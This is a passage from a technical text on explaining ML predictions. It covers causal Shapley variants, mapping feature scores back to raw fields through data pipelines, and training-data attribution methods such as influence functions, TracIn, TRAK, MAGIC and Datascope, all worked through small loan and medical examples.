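Martin and Haufe's remedy, cc-Shapley (for "causal context"), treats the feature under study differently from the others, which they call its context. We *observe* the feature and *set* the context from outside. The contribution of feature Xⱼ in the context S is

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and the usual Shapley weights then average these contributions. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 130 from outside, for example with an infusion, the value no longer says anything about diabetes. There is nothing for breakfast to explain away, so its contribution is zero. The paper proves that a feature with no unblocked path to the outcome in the causal diagram always gets zero.

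Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, are calculated from the outcome Y when both the feature and its context are set. The table compares the methods for the same patient, in percentage points, assuming that the model gives the exact probabilities.

| Method | What it explains | Breakfast | Glucose | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley | The model's output | −9 | −6 | −15 |
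| Causal Shapley | The model's output | −19 | +4 | −15 |
| do-Shapley | The outcome, through causes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | What each feature reveals about the outcome | 0 | −6 | −6 |

The zeros for do-Shapley are correct, since neither breakfast nor a glucose reading causes diabetes, but they don't help a doctor who wants to know which measurements are informative. The −6 for glucose also makes sense, because after that breakfast a reading of 130 is much closer to the average without diabetes (119) than to the average with it (159).

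Breakfast loses 9 points under cc-Shapley, but the glucose score is the same as under conditional Shapley, so the scores no longer add up to the gap between this patient's probability and the average. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that cc-Shapley values generally don't add up in this way, which means the method can't fully account for an individual prediction. They accept the unequal treatment of the features as necessary to remove the false association.

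The cc-Shapley value also describes the best possible predictor rather than any particular model. Breakfast would still get a value of zero even if a badly trained model relied on it. The marginal score is more useful for a developer debugging that model. Martin and Haufe write that one could use the model's outputs in place of the outcome, and expect similar results if the model is accurate.

They tested the method on several kinds of data. In an artificial example with blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI), ordinary Shapley values suggested that a high BMI makes diabetes less likely. The cc-Shapley values suggested that it makes diabetes more likely, which was correct because the researchers had made BMI a cause of diabetes in the equations they wrote for the example.

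The real data came from a 2005 study by Sachs and colleagues of proteins that affect each other in cells. The task was to predict the level of the protein PKA. When the other proteins were ignored, higher levels of the protein PKC went with slightly higher levels of PKA. Ordinary Shapley values gave PKC a mixed or even negative role, while the cc-Shapley values kept it slightly positive. For a third protein, Jnk, both methods agreed with the pairwise comparison with PKA.

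This fits the theory, because several colliders connect PKC with PKA in the assumed diagram. But nobody knows the correct importance scores for these proteins. Agreement with the one-feature comparison is weak evidence, since Shapley values are meant to account for features that matter in combination. The artificial BMI example is better evidence that the method works as intended when the diagram is right.

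### Where the causal graph comes from

These methods all assume that someone, usually an expert, can say how the features affect each other. For m features there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs to consider, which is 21 for the bicycle model and 435 for a model with 30 features, so few people will work through every pair for a large model.

A partial order is much easier to provide. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) describe *shapr*, a software package that computes marginal, conditional, asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order and states for each group whether hidden common causes link its members. For the bicycle data, the date trend comes first, then the two season variables, then the four weather variables. The user assumes hidden common causes only within the season group and leaves open how the weather variables affect each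 other.

This simplification can cause errors, because the method allows hidden common causes only within a group and treats any dependence between an earlier group and a later one as causal. For instance, a lender might put education in the first group and income in the second. If the wealth of an applicant's parents affected both, the method would attribute some of that wealth's influence to education.

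Another option is to learn the graph from data, which is possible under special conditions. In one experiment, Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random sets of linear equations with noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, and an existing algorithm learned the graphs well enough for the collider effects to disappear. In real data, the relations may not be linear, or there may be hidden common causes. Without these special conditions, several graphs usually fit the data equally well. Some algorithms allow for hidden common causes, but they tend to leave the direction or meaning of many arrows undecided.

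The four-row table of scores for x₁ and x₂ shows how a wrong graph can change the scores. If a hidden common cause links the features but an analyst assumes that x₁ causes x₂, the report will give x₁ a causal score of 1 or an asymmetric score of 2 instead of the correct 0. Checking the total or the fit to the data can't reveal the mistake, because the scores add up to 6 in every row and every row fits the data.

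In the diabetes example, one reversed arrow is enough to undo cc-Shapley's correction. Suppose an analyst believes that high glucose causes diabetes and draws the arrow from G to Y. No feature is then an effect of the outcome, and one of Martin and Haufe's lemmas implies that cc-Shapley gives the same scores as ordinary conditional Shapley. Breakfast again gets a score of −9, which readers may trust more because it comes from a causal method.

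When several causal graphs are plausible, it is best to compute the scores under each one. If x₁ gets 1 under one graph and 0 under another, the explanation should report both scores and what someone would need to find out to choose between the graphs. If a feature's score hardly changes from graph to graph, it doesn't matter for that feature which graph is right.

Even with a correct graph, hidden common causes can make it impossible to determine the effect of an intervention from the data. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that do-Shapley values can be determined if and only if the effect of setting each feature on its own can be. With 20 features, a team can therefore run 20 checks before training anything, instead of discovering halfway through a long calculation that one of the terms can't be determined.

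### What the calculation costs

Computing a Shapley value requires v(S) for every set S of features, and d features have 2^d sets. Asymmetric Shapley values require far fewer sets because they use only feature orderings that respect the causal order. With the three groups in the bicycle example, only 20 of the 128 sets respect that order.

Causal values use all the sets unless the user samples them, and each set requires simulating how the unknown features respond. The package *shapr* runs each simulation in steps that follow the causal order, so the simulated season feeds into the simulated weather. Jullum and colleagues warn that this can be slow with the more flexible models of the features, because every step after the first must run separately for each simulated case.

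The cc-Shapley method requires still more computation because it trains two models for each combination of a feature and a context. With ten features, each feature has 512 contexts, so a straightforward calculation would train 10 × 512 × 2 = 10,240 models. Martin and Haufe say that the method doesn't scale in this form and leave faster approximations to others.

Witter and colleagues found an exact shortcut for computing do-Shapley values. If x₁ affects the outcome only through x₃, setting x₁ makes no difference once x₃ is set. Many sets of features therefore have the same value, and an algorithm can find the groups of equivalent sets and evaluate each group once. With d features, the number of groups ranges from about d to 2^d, depending on the causal graph. For 20 features, that is from about 20 to more than a million. On 156 real datasets with learned graphs, the number was often well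 below the maximum.

These tests measure speed and numerical accuracy. Witter and colleagues learned the graphs from the data, turned any undecided links into arrows with a simple rule, and treated the results as the true graphs. They mention sensitivity to a wrong graph as a topic for future work.

The shortcut also helps little in explaining a typical model's output. It works when some features affect the outcome only through others. A model that takes all 20 features as inputs has a direct arrow from each feature to its output, so no feature can block another and all 2^20 sets may have different values. The shortcut can help with questions about the world, or with models that use only a few of the features directly.

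## Carrying feature scores back to the fields that were collected

Feature-importance methods score the model's input columns, but the people who ask about a decision usually know the collected fields, such as their income and debts. The refused loan applicant has never seen her debt ratio and may not realise that it is calculated partly from her income, so she can hardly check or dispute its score.

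The simplest way to score the collected fields is to treat feature construction and the model as one function. If g constructs the features and f is the model, then f(g(raw)) takes the collected fields as inputs and gives the same prediction. Shapley values only require running a function on changed inputs, so we can compute them for f(g(raw)) as well as for f.

### The loan example, scored twice

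The applicant scores −30 and the comparison applicant scores 15, a difference of −45. We can divide this difference with Shapley values, using the comparison applicant's value for every unknown input.

The model is a weighted sum, so a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the two applicants. Income gets 10 × (2 − 4) = −20, and the debt ratio gets −100 × (0.5 − 0.25) = −25. To score the fields, we change income and debt payment and recompute the ratio from them. Both applicants pay 1, so the debt payment scores 0 and income gets the whole −45 difference in the model's output.

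| | Scored by feature | Scored by collected field |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −20 | −45 |
| Debt ratio | −25 | |
| Debt payment | | 0 |
| Sum | −45 | −45 |

Debt looks like the main reason for the refusal when the scores are given by feature, but income is the only reason when they are given by field. Both columns are correct, but the −25 compares the applicant with somebody who also earns 2 and has a ratio of 0.25, which means a debt payment of 0.5 that neither applicant makes. A developer can use that number to see what the ratio contributes to the model, while the applicant needs to know that her ratio is higher only because her income is lower.

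The 0 for debt means only that debt doesn't explain the difference from this particular comparison applicant. Paying less could still help.

If the applicant's debt payment is 1.2, both fields differ, and we need the score for all four combinations:

| | Debt payment 1 | Debt payment 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income 4 | 15 | 10 |
| Income 2 | −30 | −40 |

The difference is now −40 − 15 = −55, and the Shapley values are

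φ_income = ½(−30 − 15) + ½(−40 − 10) = −47.5

φ_debt = ½(10 − 15) + ½(−40 + 30) = −7.5

The feature scores would be −20 for income and −35 for the ratio. Income contributes −27.5 of the ratio's score and debt contributes −7.5, but working out this split requires knowing how the lender computes the ratio.

Shapley Flow scores the arrows of a causal graph, so the feature scores and the field scores would correspond to two cuts through the same graph. But a graph of the pipeline alone leaves out any effect of one field on another, such as people borrowing more after their income falls.

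The lender needs the raw row and a pipeline that it can rerun with the same settings. For example, a step that fills gaps with a median has to use the median from the time of the decision. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) uses this arrangement for a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model takes 106 columns, but the scored function includes the step that creates most of them, so each explanation has 12 scores. If the columns were scored directly, occupation alone would have 15 scores.

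### Several columns from one field

Those extra columns come from one-hot encoding, which replaces a category with a yes-or-no column for each possible value. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) point out that this encoding can produce redundant explanations. For example, an explanation may attribute a person's low predicted risk of lung cancer both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker.

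People usually score the field by adding up the scores of its columns, as Hwang and colleagues do for race. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls this "a common misconception", and a small example shows why. Suppose a lender records whether people are employed, self-employed or retired. Its model subtracts 12 points if income is low, "employed" is 0 and "self-employed" is 1. We compare a self-employed applicant on a low income with an employed applicant on a high one.

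The 12-point penalty applies only if all three conditions hold, so each of the three columns gets −4. Adding the two job columns together gives −8 for job type and leaves −4 for income. But there are only two fields, and both are required for the penalty, so each should get −6.

The first calculation goes wrong because it treats the job columns as if they could change independently, so it runs the model on people who are both employed and self-employed, and on people with no job type. For marginal Shapley values, adding the columns' scores gives the right result if the model is a weighted sum of its columns, but the result can be wrong when columns interact, as they do in most models built from decision trees.

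Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove that conditional Shapley values are correct if all the columns from one field become known together. They also measured the error from adding up the columns' separate scores, using an artificial model with one categorical and three numerical variables. In a case they show in detail, the sum often had the opposite sign to the correct score. The numerical variables' scores were wrong too, since all the scores have to add up to the same total. In almost all of 1,000 new cases, the errors could be very large.

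For marginal scores, "On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models" recommends the Owen value, which averages only over orders in which columns from the same field are consecutive. The Owen values of the job columns add up to the correct −6. Including the encoding in the scored function gives the same answer and requires less theory.

### What can be undone

Patel proves that when a preparation step turns one column into one other column, putting it inside the scored function gives exactly the same SHAP scores as applying it to the data first. This is because marginal Shapley values are the same whether we mix the person's values with someone else's before or after such a step. The debt ratio behaves differently because it combines two fields, and one-hot encoding does too because it splits one field into several columns.

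Reversing the pipeline's steps matters when a team has only the finished feature scores, or wants to show the original values next to those scores. Rerunning the pipeline from the collected fields never requires reversing a step.

| Step | What the team has to keep | Can it recover the original value from the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot encoding | Which columns came from which field | Yes |
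| Scaling | The mean and standard deviation it used | Yes |
| Grouping into bins or broader categories | The collected value | No, only the bin or category |
| Filling in a missing value | A mark showing that the value is a guess | No, because nobody collected one |
| Averaging several values | Every value in the average | No |
| Encoding built from the target | The lookup table and the records behind it | Only if no two categories have the same number |

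The last four rows depend on provenance records.

A binned feature's score belongs to the original field, but the field's value affects the score only by determining the bin. In one of Patel's versions of the census data, the pipeline replaces every age below 41.3 with 29.2. A 20-year-old and a 41-year-old get the same age score if their other features match, but turning 42 can change the score a great deal.

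Filled-in values can make an explanation false even when the arithmetic is right. A lender had no recorded income for an applicant with a debt payment of 1, so it filled in the median income of 4, and she scored 15. Someone who earns 3 and also pays 1 scores −3.3, so she gets 18.3 points for income compared with that person. Telling her that her income of 4 helped would be wrong, because the lender doesn't know what she earns. The lender should tell her that it had no income for her and assumed 4.

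A team can score the individual readings behind an average only if it kept them, because they can't be recovered from the average alone. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.3 for each extra beat per minute in a patient's average pulse. A patient with readings of 60, 70 and 110 averages 80, so her score is 6 points higher than that of a patient with three readings of 60. Of those 6 points, the 60 contributes 0, the 70 contributes 1 and the 110 contributes 5. A doctor can then check whether the 110 was a measurement error.

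Scores are harder to carry back when a feature averages over other people. A lender might replace each postcode with the average income there, or with the share of past borrowers there who defaulted (target encoding). If we treat the lookup table as fixed, the whole score goes to the applicant's postcode. But suppose 3 of 20 past borrowers in her postcode defaulted, against 5% in the comparison postcode, and the model's weight on this share is −200. Her postcode gets −200 × (0.15 − 0.05) = −20. If one of the three defaults was a clerical error, the correct score is −10. Half of her postcode score then comes from an error in another borrower's record, which can't be detected from her own row.

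The analyst also has to choose where collection begins. The debt payment, for example, may be a total that a credit agency computed from several loans, so a field that the lender treats as raw data can be a feature that the agency built.

### Raw data or something easier to read

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that explanations for people without machine learning expertise need an *interpretable feature space*, a version of the data meant for human readers. They draw on their experience of explaining models to such people in five fields, where the best version differed from project to project.

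In child welfare, screeners received a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The score came from a linear regression with more than 400 features, which people had chosen by hand and described in ordinary language. Most of the confusion and distrust still came from the features. For the feature "role of child is sibling is FALSE", screeners preferred a plain statement such as "the child has no siblings". One expert saw that missing dates of birth for two parents lowered the predicted risk and couldn't imagine why that would protect a child. Better wording wouldn't have answered this objection, because the expert understood the feature but doubted its connection with the outcome.

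Security analysts had a model that looked for computers that malware might be controlling, using features such as the number of failed requests to look up internet addresses. The analysts found the raw logs of those requests more useful than the features, because they had to investigate the specific addresses. The difficulty was picking out the relevant log entries, which requires an accurate link from each feature back to its source.

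Six clinicians used a model that predicted complications after heart surgery, and they found summary features, such as a patient's average pulse, harder to interpret than the original signals. In online education, by contrast, people found abstract concepts such as "participation" most useful, provided they could see what went into them.

Zytek and colleagues warn that combining features into a broad concept such as "socioeconomic factors" could conceal the effect of race. They distinguish features that readers can *track* to the raw data from features that readers could also recompute themselves. "Test grade over time" is trackable, but readers can't recompute it without knowing whether it is, for example, the slope of a trend line or the latest grade minus the average. An applicant can recompute the debt ratio if the lender shows them both fields and the division.

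These lessons come from the researchers' own projects, mostly from working with users rather than from controlled comparisons. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure how understandable features seem to people before anyone trains a model. They developed two short questionnaires, one for numerical features and one for categorical features, using 1,440 participants and nine features from lending, medicine and hiring. The questionnaires measure whether people feel they understand what a feature means and why a model would use it. A developer could give them to future users and favour the features with higher ratings.

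The ratings record how well people *think* they understand, and people can overestimate this. An earlier study that Zytek and colleagues describe used a harder test, in which 35 people received the definition and formula of each feature and were asked to calculate its value for new data.

### Translating finished scores

*Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a Python system that gives explanations in readable terms, so a team doesn't have to write new code for every preparation step and explanation method. Developers specify which preparation steps the model needs, which the explanation method needs, and which help the reader. Pyreal prepares the data, computes the explanation, and then undoes the steps that make it harder to read, working on the explanation itself.

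For example, a house-price dataset may give a location as latitude and longitude. The model might need a yes-or-no column for each neighbourhood, while the explanation method might need a single neighbourhood column. Readers of the explanation would see a name such as "Oceanview (San Francisco)".

Each preparation step has its own rule for translating scores. Pyreal adds up the scores of one-hot columns, leaves the scores of scaled features unchanged, and gives a bin's score to the original value. Columns that the model doesn't use get a score of 0. If a step can't be reversed, such as adding several features together, Pyreal either skips that step or stops there and shows the explanation in the form it has reached.

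Pyreal adds up one-hot scores, the shortcut that gave −8 instead of −6, so its translated scores can be wrong for models with interactions. The 0 for unused columns also needs care, because the correct score for a debt payment of 1.2 was −7.5 even though the model never sees that column. The paper leaves a formal check of whether translated explanations remain faithful to the model for future work.

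Readers with little data experience preferred the translated versions. In one study, 94 participants rated explanations from 1 to 5 for usefulness. The 28 with little experience of data and none of real estate gave Pyreal's translated explanations an average of 3.06 and the untranslated ones 2.40. One of them, referring to a scaled value, asked, "what does -0.58 bedrooms mean?" The 36 with more data experience slightly preferred the untranslated versions, by 3.01 to 2.73. In a second study, however, 20 new participants saw the two versions side by side, and both groups usually chose Pyreal's. Those with little experience chose it in 110 of 120 comparisons, and the others in 61 of 80.

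Participants rated how useful an explanation seemed, so the studies can't show whether they drew correct conclusions from it. One encouraging sign is that participants in the first study questioned the model's reasoning in seven comments on the translated explanations, but in only one comment on the others. One of the seven said that income had too much influence on the price.

### How much the representation changes the scores

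Hwang and colleagues tested how much a routine choice of data representation can change an explanation. They used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and census data on 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature. When the researchers kept the model fixed but sorted ages into 12 bins of equal width and replaced each age with the median of its bin, age became only the fifth most important feature for that person.

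In other experiments they trained a new model for each way of grouping ages, and age's rank changed by as many as 20 places for some people. The dataset has only eight features, so the ranking must have counted one-hot columns separately. With a second dataset, about public health insurance, merging White and Black people into one category brought the score for race close to zero.

If a developer retrains a model on merged categories, the model can no longer use the race column to treat White and Black people differently. A score near zero may then describe the new model accurately, although other features could still carry information about race. If the model stays fixed and only the explanation uses grouped data, the explanation describes a pipeline that didn't make the decision. The paper describes its race experiment both ways, so it's unclear which problem the result shows. Hwang and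 colleagues warn that a company could choose its groupings to hide a model's use of a protected attribute, and they recommend that audits also cover data preparation.

Scores can also change because common versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, even when the representation stays the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained one refusal by a credit model twice, and the two lists of top three features had none in common. A comparison of explanations before and after a pipeline change should therefore also include a rerun with nothing changed.

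Patel kept the model fixed and grouped the ages of 120 people in the census data into 3, 5 or 10 bins, using either bins of equal width or bins with roughly equal numbers of people. In all six versions, the SHAP score for age typically changed 2.4 to 59 times as much as it did between reruns. The score from LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, changed more than it did between reruns in only two of the six versions, partly because LIME scores vary more from run to run.

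The order of the features hardly changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. This is a much smaller change than a shift of 20 places, but Patel reports typical changes in a ranking of 12 whole fields, while the 20-place shift was an extreme case in a longer list of columns. Someone who only wants the three main reasons for a prediction would probably not notice the grouping.

The size of the scores is less reliable. With three equal-width bins, the predicted class changed for only 5.8% of people, but 94% kept the same class and had a clearly different score for age. So even when decisions stay the same after a change in representation, the old explanations may not apply. It is safest to explain each decision using the pipeline that produced it, including the same bins and fill-in values.

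## Tracing a prediction to training records and their sources

Scores for features or collected fields explain an output in terms of the input row. The output also depends on the training records, which describe other people, so a mistake in one of them can change the prediction for someone whose own data are correct. Training-data attribution estimates how an output would change if particular records had been left out of training.

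### Leaving a record out

Write f(D) for the output that one case gets from a model trained on the dataset D. The effect of removing a set of records S is

Δ(S) = f(D without S) − f(D)

The exact way to find it is to retrain without S, using the same settings.

Suppose a lender's model predicts how many days late a borrower will pay by giving everyone the average of five past loans. Those loans were paid 2, 4, 4, 14 and 14 days late, so the prediction is 38/5 = 7.6 days. Removing one of the 14-day records changes the prediction to 24/4 = 6 days, an effect of −1.6 days.

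Neural network training usually starts from random parameters and takes the records in random order, so training twice on the same data gives two different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore distinguishes how newly trained models would behave on average without a given record from how one particular model would have behaved without it. Answering the second question requires using the same random choices when training with and without the record. A refused applicant is asking about the particular model that refused her, while a developer deciding whether to buy a dataset probably cares more about the average.

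### The influence function

Retraining once for each of a million records is out of the question for most models. An influence function estimates all the effects from the model that already exists. The derivation has four steps:

1. Training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest total loss. If gᵢ is the gradient of record i's loss (how the loss changes as the parameters move) and wᵢ is the record's weight, then at the lowest point Σ wᵢgᵢ = 0. Every weight is 1 to begin with.
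2. If we change one weight slightly, θ has to move until the sum is zero again. Differentiating the equation gives dθ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹gᵢ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and it measures how strongly the data as a whole hold the parameters in place.
3. Removing the record takes its weight from 1 to 0. We assume that the slope stays the same all the way, so θ changes by about H⁻¹gᵢ.
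4. Multiplying by the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters turns this into a change in the output: Δ ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹gᵢ.

For the average, the loss of a record with value z is ½(θ − z)², so the gradient for the record with value 14 is 7.6 − 14 = −6.4. Each record adds 1 to H, so H is 5. The estimated effect is −6.4/5 = −1.28, while the true effect is −1.6.

The estimate is too small because step 3 uses the Hessian of all five records, although only four remain after the 14 is removed. With H = 4 the answer would be −6.4/4 = −1.6. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) study this correction, known as the one-step Newton approximation, in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. It is exact for squared losses like this one, but it needs a new matrix inversion for each set of records to be removed. The ordinary influence function uses one Hessian for all of them.

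Steps 1 and 2 are difficult for neural networks. Their loss has many local minima, training often stops before reaching one, and H is far too large to invert. EK-FAC, a widely used method, replaces H with a simpler matrix. MAGIC avoids H by working backward through the training steps and adding up how each record's weight affected the output at each one. It gives the exact slope but still assumes that the slope stays the same down to a weight of zero. For the average of five loans, it would also give −1.28.

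### TracIn, datamodels, TRAK and Data Shapley

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates how much a training record changed the model's loss on a case of interest. Each time training uses the record, the parameters move slightly, and the loss on the case changes by roughly the learning rate (the step size) times the dot product of the loss gradients for the record and the case. TracIn sums these estimated changes over a few versions of the model saved during training.

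The same sum can be calculated for the lender's prediction instead of its loss. Suppose training starts from a prediction of 0 and uses all five records at every step, with a learning rate of 0.1. In the first step, one of the 14s pushes the prediction up by 0.1 × 14 = 1.4. Near the end, it still adds 0.1 × (14 − 7.6) = 0.64 per step, while the smaller values pull the prediction back down. That record's total is 7.9 after 10 steps and 14.3 after 20, although the prediction hardly changes between the two. So a TracIn score shows how strongly a record pushed the prediction compared with other records, but not how much removing the record would change it.

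To build a datamodel, a developer trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a linear regression that predicts the output based on which records were included. With subsets of three loans, the average prediction is 8.67 when a given 14 is included and 6 when it isn't. The difference of 2.67 is larger than 1.6 because each record has more influence in a smaller dataset. The results come from actual retraining, but the regression has a coefficient for every record, so fitting it can take thousands of training runs.

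TRAK, from 2023, is meant to give similar answers with less computation. It treats the network as a linear model near its trained parameters, with the gradients as features. It compresses the gradients by random projection, applies a formula for the effect of removing records from a linear model's training data, and averages the results over several trained networks.

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, uses the Shapley formula with training records as the players. A record's value is its average contribution, usually to accuracy on a validation set, over subsets of every size. If a model with no data predicts 0, each 14 has a Shapley value of 4.85 for the lender's prediction, and the five records' values add up to 7.6. There are too many subsets to train on them all, so researchers sample subsets or use a simpler model.

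| Method | What it approximates | Main cost | Score for one of the 14s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The effect of removing the record from the full dataset | One calculation with the inverse Hessian for each output | 1.28 |
| TracIn | The record's push on the model during training | Gradients at several saved stages of training | 7.9 after 10 steps |
| Datamodel | The record's average effect in random subsets of one size | Many training runs | 2.67 for subsets of three |
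| TRAK | The effect of removal in a linear stand-in for the network | Gradients of all records in several trained models | Not needed, as the model is already linear |
| Data Shapley | The record's average contribution over subsets of all sizes | Up to 2ⁿ training runs | 4.85 |

The scores are positive because having the record in the data raises the prediction. The record's true effect is 1.6, and only the influence function is meant to estimate it. The Shapley value of 4.85 is correct, but someone who reads it as the change in the prediction if the record were removed would be wrong by a factor of three.

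### Removing everything that came from one source

Suppose only one loan was 14 days late, and a join copied its record into two rows. Without that record, both rows would be missing and the prediction would be 10/3 = 3.33, a change of −4.27. This is more than twice the effect of removing one row, because the remaining copy still raises the average. The influence function predicts a change of −2.56, twice its estimate for a single row.

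Two rows with the value 14 could be two late loans or one loan counted twice, and the provenance record shows which. If the rows have the provenance polynomials *ab* and *ac*, setting *a* to 0 removes both, so they belong in the same test.

A source can be decisive even when no single part of it seems to matter. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the data include group 1 or 2 *and* group 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one group leaves the output at 1. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of ¼, so adding the values predicts ½ for any two remaining groups. But the output is 1 if groups 1 and 3 remain and 0 if groups 1 and 2 remain, a difference that no list of scores for individual groups can represent.

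Koh and colleagues used real data to test how accurately the summed influences of individual records estimate the effect of removing them as a group. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and images. For each dataset, they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the records. To make the test hard, they mostly chose records that had something in common. They then compared each group's summed influence with the result of retraining without that group.

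The influence function usually underestimated each group's effect, often by a lot, but it ranked the groups accurately, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues found this surprising and constructed counterexamples showing that it isn't guaranteed. The training loss of their models also has a single lowest point, unlike that of neural networks.

Researchers have also scored the influence of natural sources of data. In a task about chemicals and diseases, the sources were rules that label sentences automatically. A rule's influence correlated with the number of sentences it labelled, but not with the accuracy of its labels. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, a worker's influence was unrelated to how many pairs they had written. The number of records a source contributes can therefore be a poor guide to which source matters most.

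If the loan was really 4 days late and someone mistyped it, the right comparison is with what the model would predict from the correct number, rather than with the row removed. Correcting both rows gives 18/5 = 3.6, a change of −4, while deleting them gives a change of −4.27. The results are close here, but for a source with thousands of mildly wrong rows, deleting and correcting could have very different effects.

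### Checking the scores by retraining

The standard check is the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same share of the records, such as 1%.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the output for the case.
3. Predict the same outputs by adding up the attribution scores.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many cases.

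A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The LDS doesn't measure whether the estimated effects are the right size. If we remove any two of the five loans, the influence function's estimate is exactly 60% of the true change, so its LDS is 1 even though every estimate is too small. We need the size of the effects as well as their order to tell whether an applicant would have passed the lender's threshold.

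Several groups published LDS results in 2025 and 2026. Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on an image classifier, among other models. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared their own implementation of MAGIC with three methods that need less compute. They retrained GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times for the comparison. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to explain many predictions at once.

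| Study | Model and share removed | LDS of the exact slope | LDS of cheaper methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Image classifier, 1% | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0.98 | 0.18 to 0.39 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier, 1% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| Chen and colleagues | Image classifier, 5% | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Ilyas worked on both image studies, so the separate implementation by Quirke and colleagues is useful confirmation. The gap between the columns is large. A rank correlation of 0.25 leaves about 94% of the variation in the ranking unexplained, so an explanation that names the "most influential" records on that basis is close to a guess.

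Computing the exact slope with MAGIC is practical for one prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom report that it takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one graphics processor for the image classifier. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single prediction. But MAGIC has to go back through training for each new prediction, while the total computation for TRAK and EK-FAC stays roughly constant, so they are faster when there are many predictions to explain.

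Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by going back through training for mixtures of predictions. With 50 passes for 500 predictions, their best method for ranking subsets reached the LDS of 0.34 shown in the table, and with 100 passes it reached 0.45. Another method came much closer to the exact scores overall but ranked the subsets worse (0.24 with 50 passes), because it is accurate for predictions with large scores at the expense of the others, and the LDS weights all predictions equally.

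MAGIC works only if small changes in the weights given to training examples lead to small, regular changes in the trained model, and many standard training recipes have to be adjusted to achieve this. It also needs access to the training run, so an outside auditor who receives only the finished model can't use it.

All the tests in the table removed records at random, while people usually suspect records that have something in common, such as everything from one branch office. The drop from 0.91 to 0.78 as the share removed rises from 1% to 5% suggests that adding up scores gets less reliable for large groups in neural networks, and a whole source can easily be larger than 5%. If provenance already points to a suspect source, retraining once without it is better, because it takes less compute than MAGIC and measures the actual effect. Unless the random choices are fixed, a second run with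 nothing removed will show how much of the difference is due to chance. Attribution is more useful when provenance doesn't point to a suspect and there are too many sources to test one by one.

### Scoring source records through a pipeline

The methods so far score rows of the finished training table. *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines* (Karlaš, Dao and colleagues, 2022) describes Datascope, which scores rows of the original source tables instead. It computes Data Shapley values, which divide a measure such as accuracy on a validation set among those rows.

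Every training row has a provenance polynomial. For any subset of the source records, Datascope can use the polynomials to work out which training rows would exist, without running the pipeline again. It covers three kinds of pipeline:

- In a *map*, each source record becomes one training row.
- In a *fork*, one source record becomes several rows, as when a developer adds rotated copies of an image.
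- In a *one-to-many join*, each row combines two source records, and one record from the second table may be in many rows.

Computing the values still requires retraining a model for every subset. Datascope avoids this by replacing the model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the most common label among the most similar training rows. This makes the values much easier to compute, because a row can affect the prediction only in subsets that leave out enough of the rows more similar to the case than it is.

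Suppose a classifier has three training rows and copies the label of the one nearest the test point. From nearest to farthest, the rows' labels are wrong, right and wrong, so the classifier is right only if the first row is missing and the second is present. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, the rows' Shapley values are −½, ½ and 0. The first row gets the lowest value because its label causes the error, and the third gets 0 despite its wrong label because adding it never changes the score.

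Steps that depend on all the rows, such as filling gaps with a median, don't fit this scheme, because each subset could have a different median. Datascope computes the statistic once, on the full data, and uses it for every subset. It would therefore miss cases like the earlier one, in which deleting one customer's income changed the median and caused another person to be denied a loan.

Karlaš and colleagues expect such failures to be rare in large datasets, where one record hardly moves a median. This is reasonable for single records but less convincing for whole sources, since losing every customer from a wealthy district could move the median substantially. When the shortcuts fail, they recommend returning to repeated retraining on random subsets, which could take an hour for a dataset of only 1,000 records.

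To test Datascope, the researchers gave training records wrong labels, often half of them, and then corrected the records in order of score, starting with the lowest. Accuracy rose about as much per corrected record as it did with scores from repeated retraining, and sometimes more, while Datascope computed its scores up to 10,000 times faster. In another version, they divided the data among 100 imaginary providers with error rates from 0% to 100%, scored each provider as a whole, and corrected all of a provider's labels together.

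Scoring by provider matters because a source's value differs from the sum of its rows' values. If the two 14s come from one loan record, that record has a Shapley value of 7.68, while the values of the two rows scored separately add up to 9.71.

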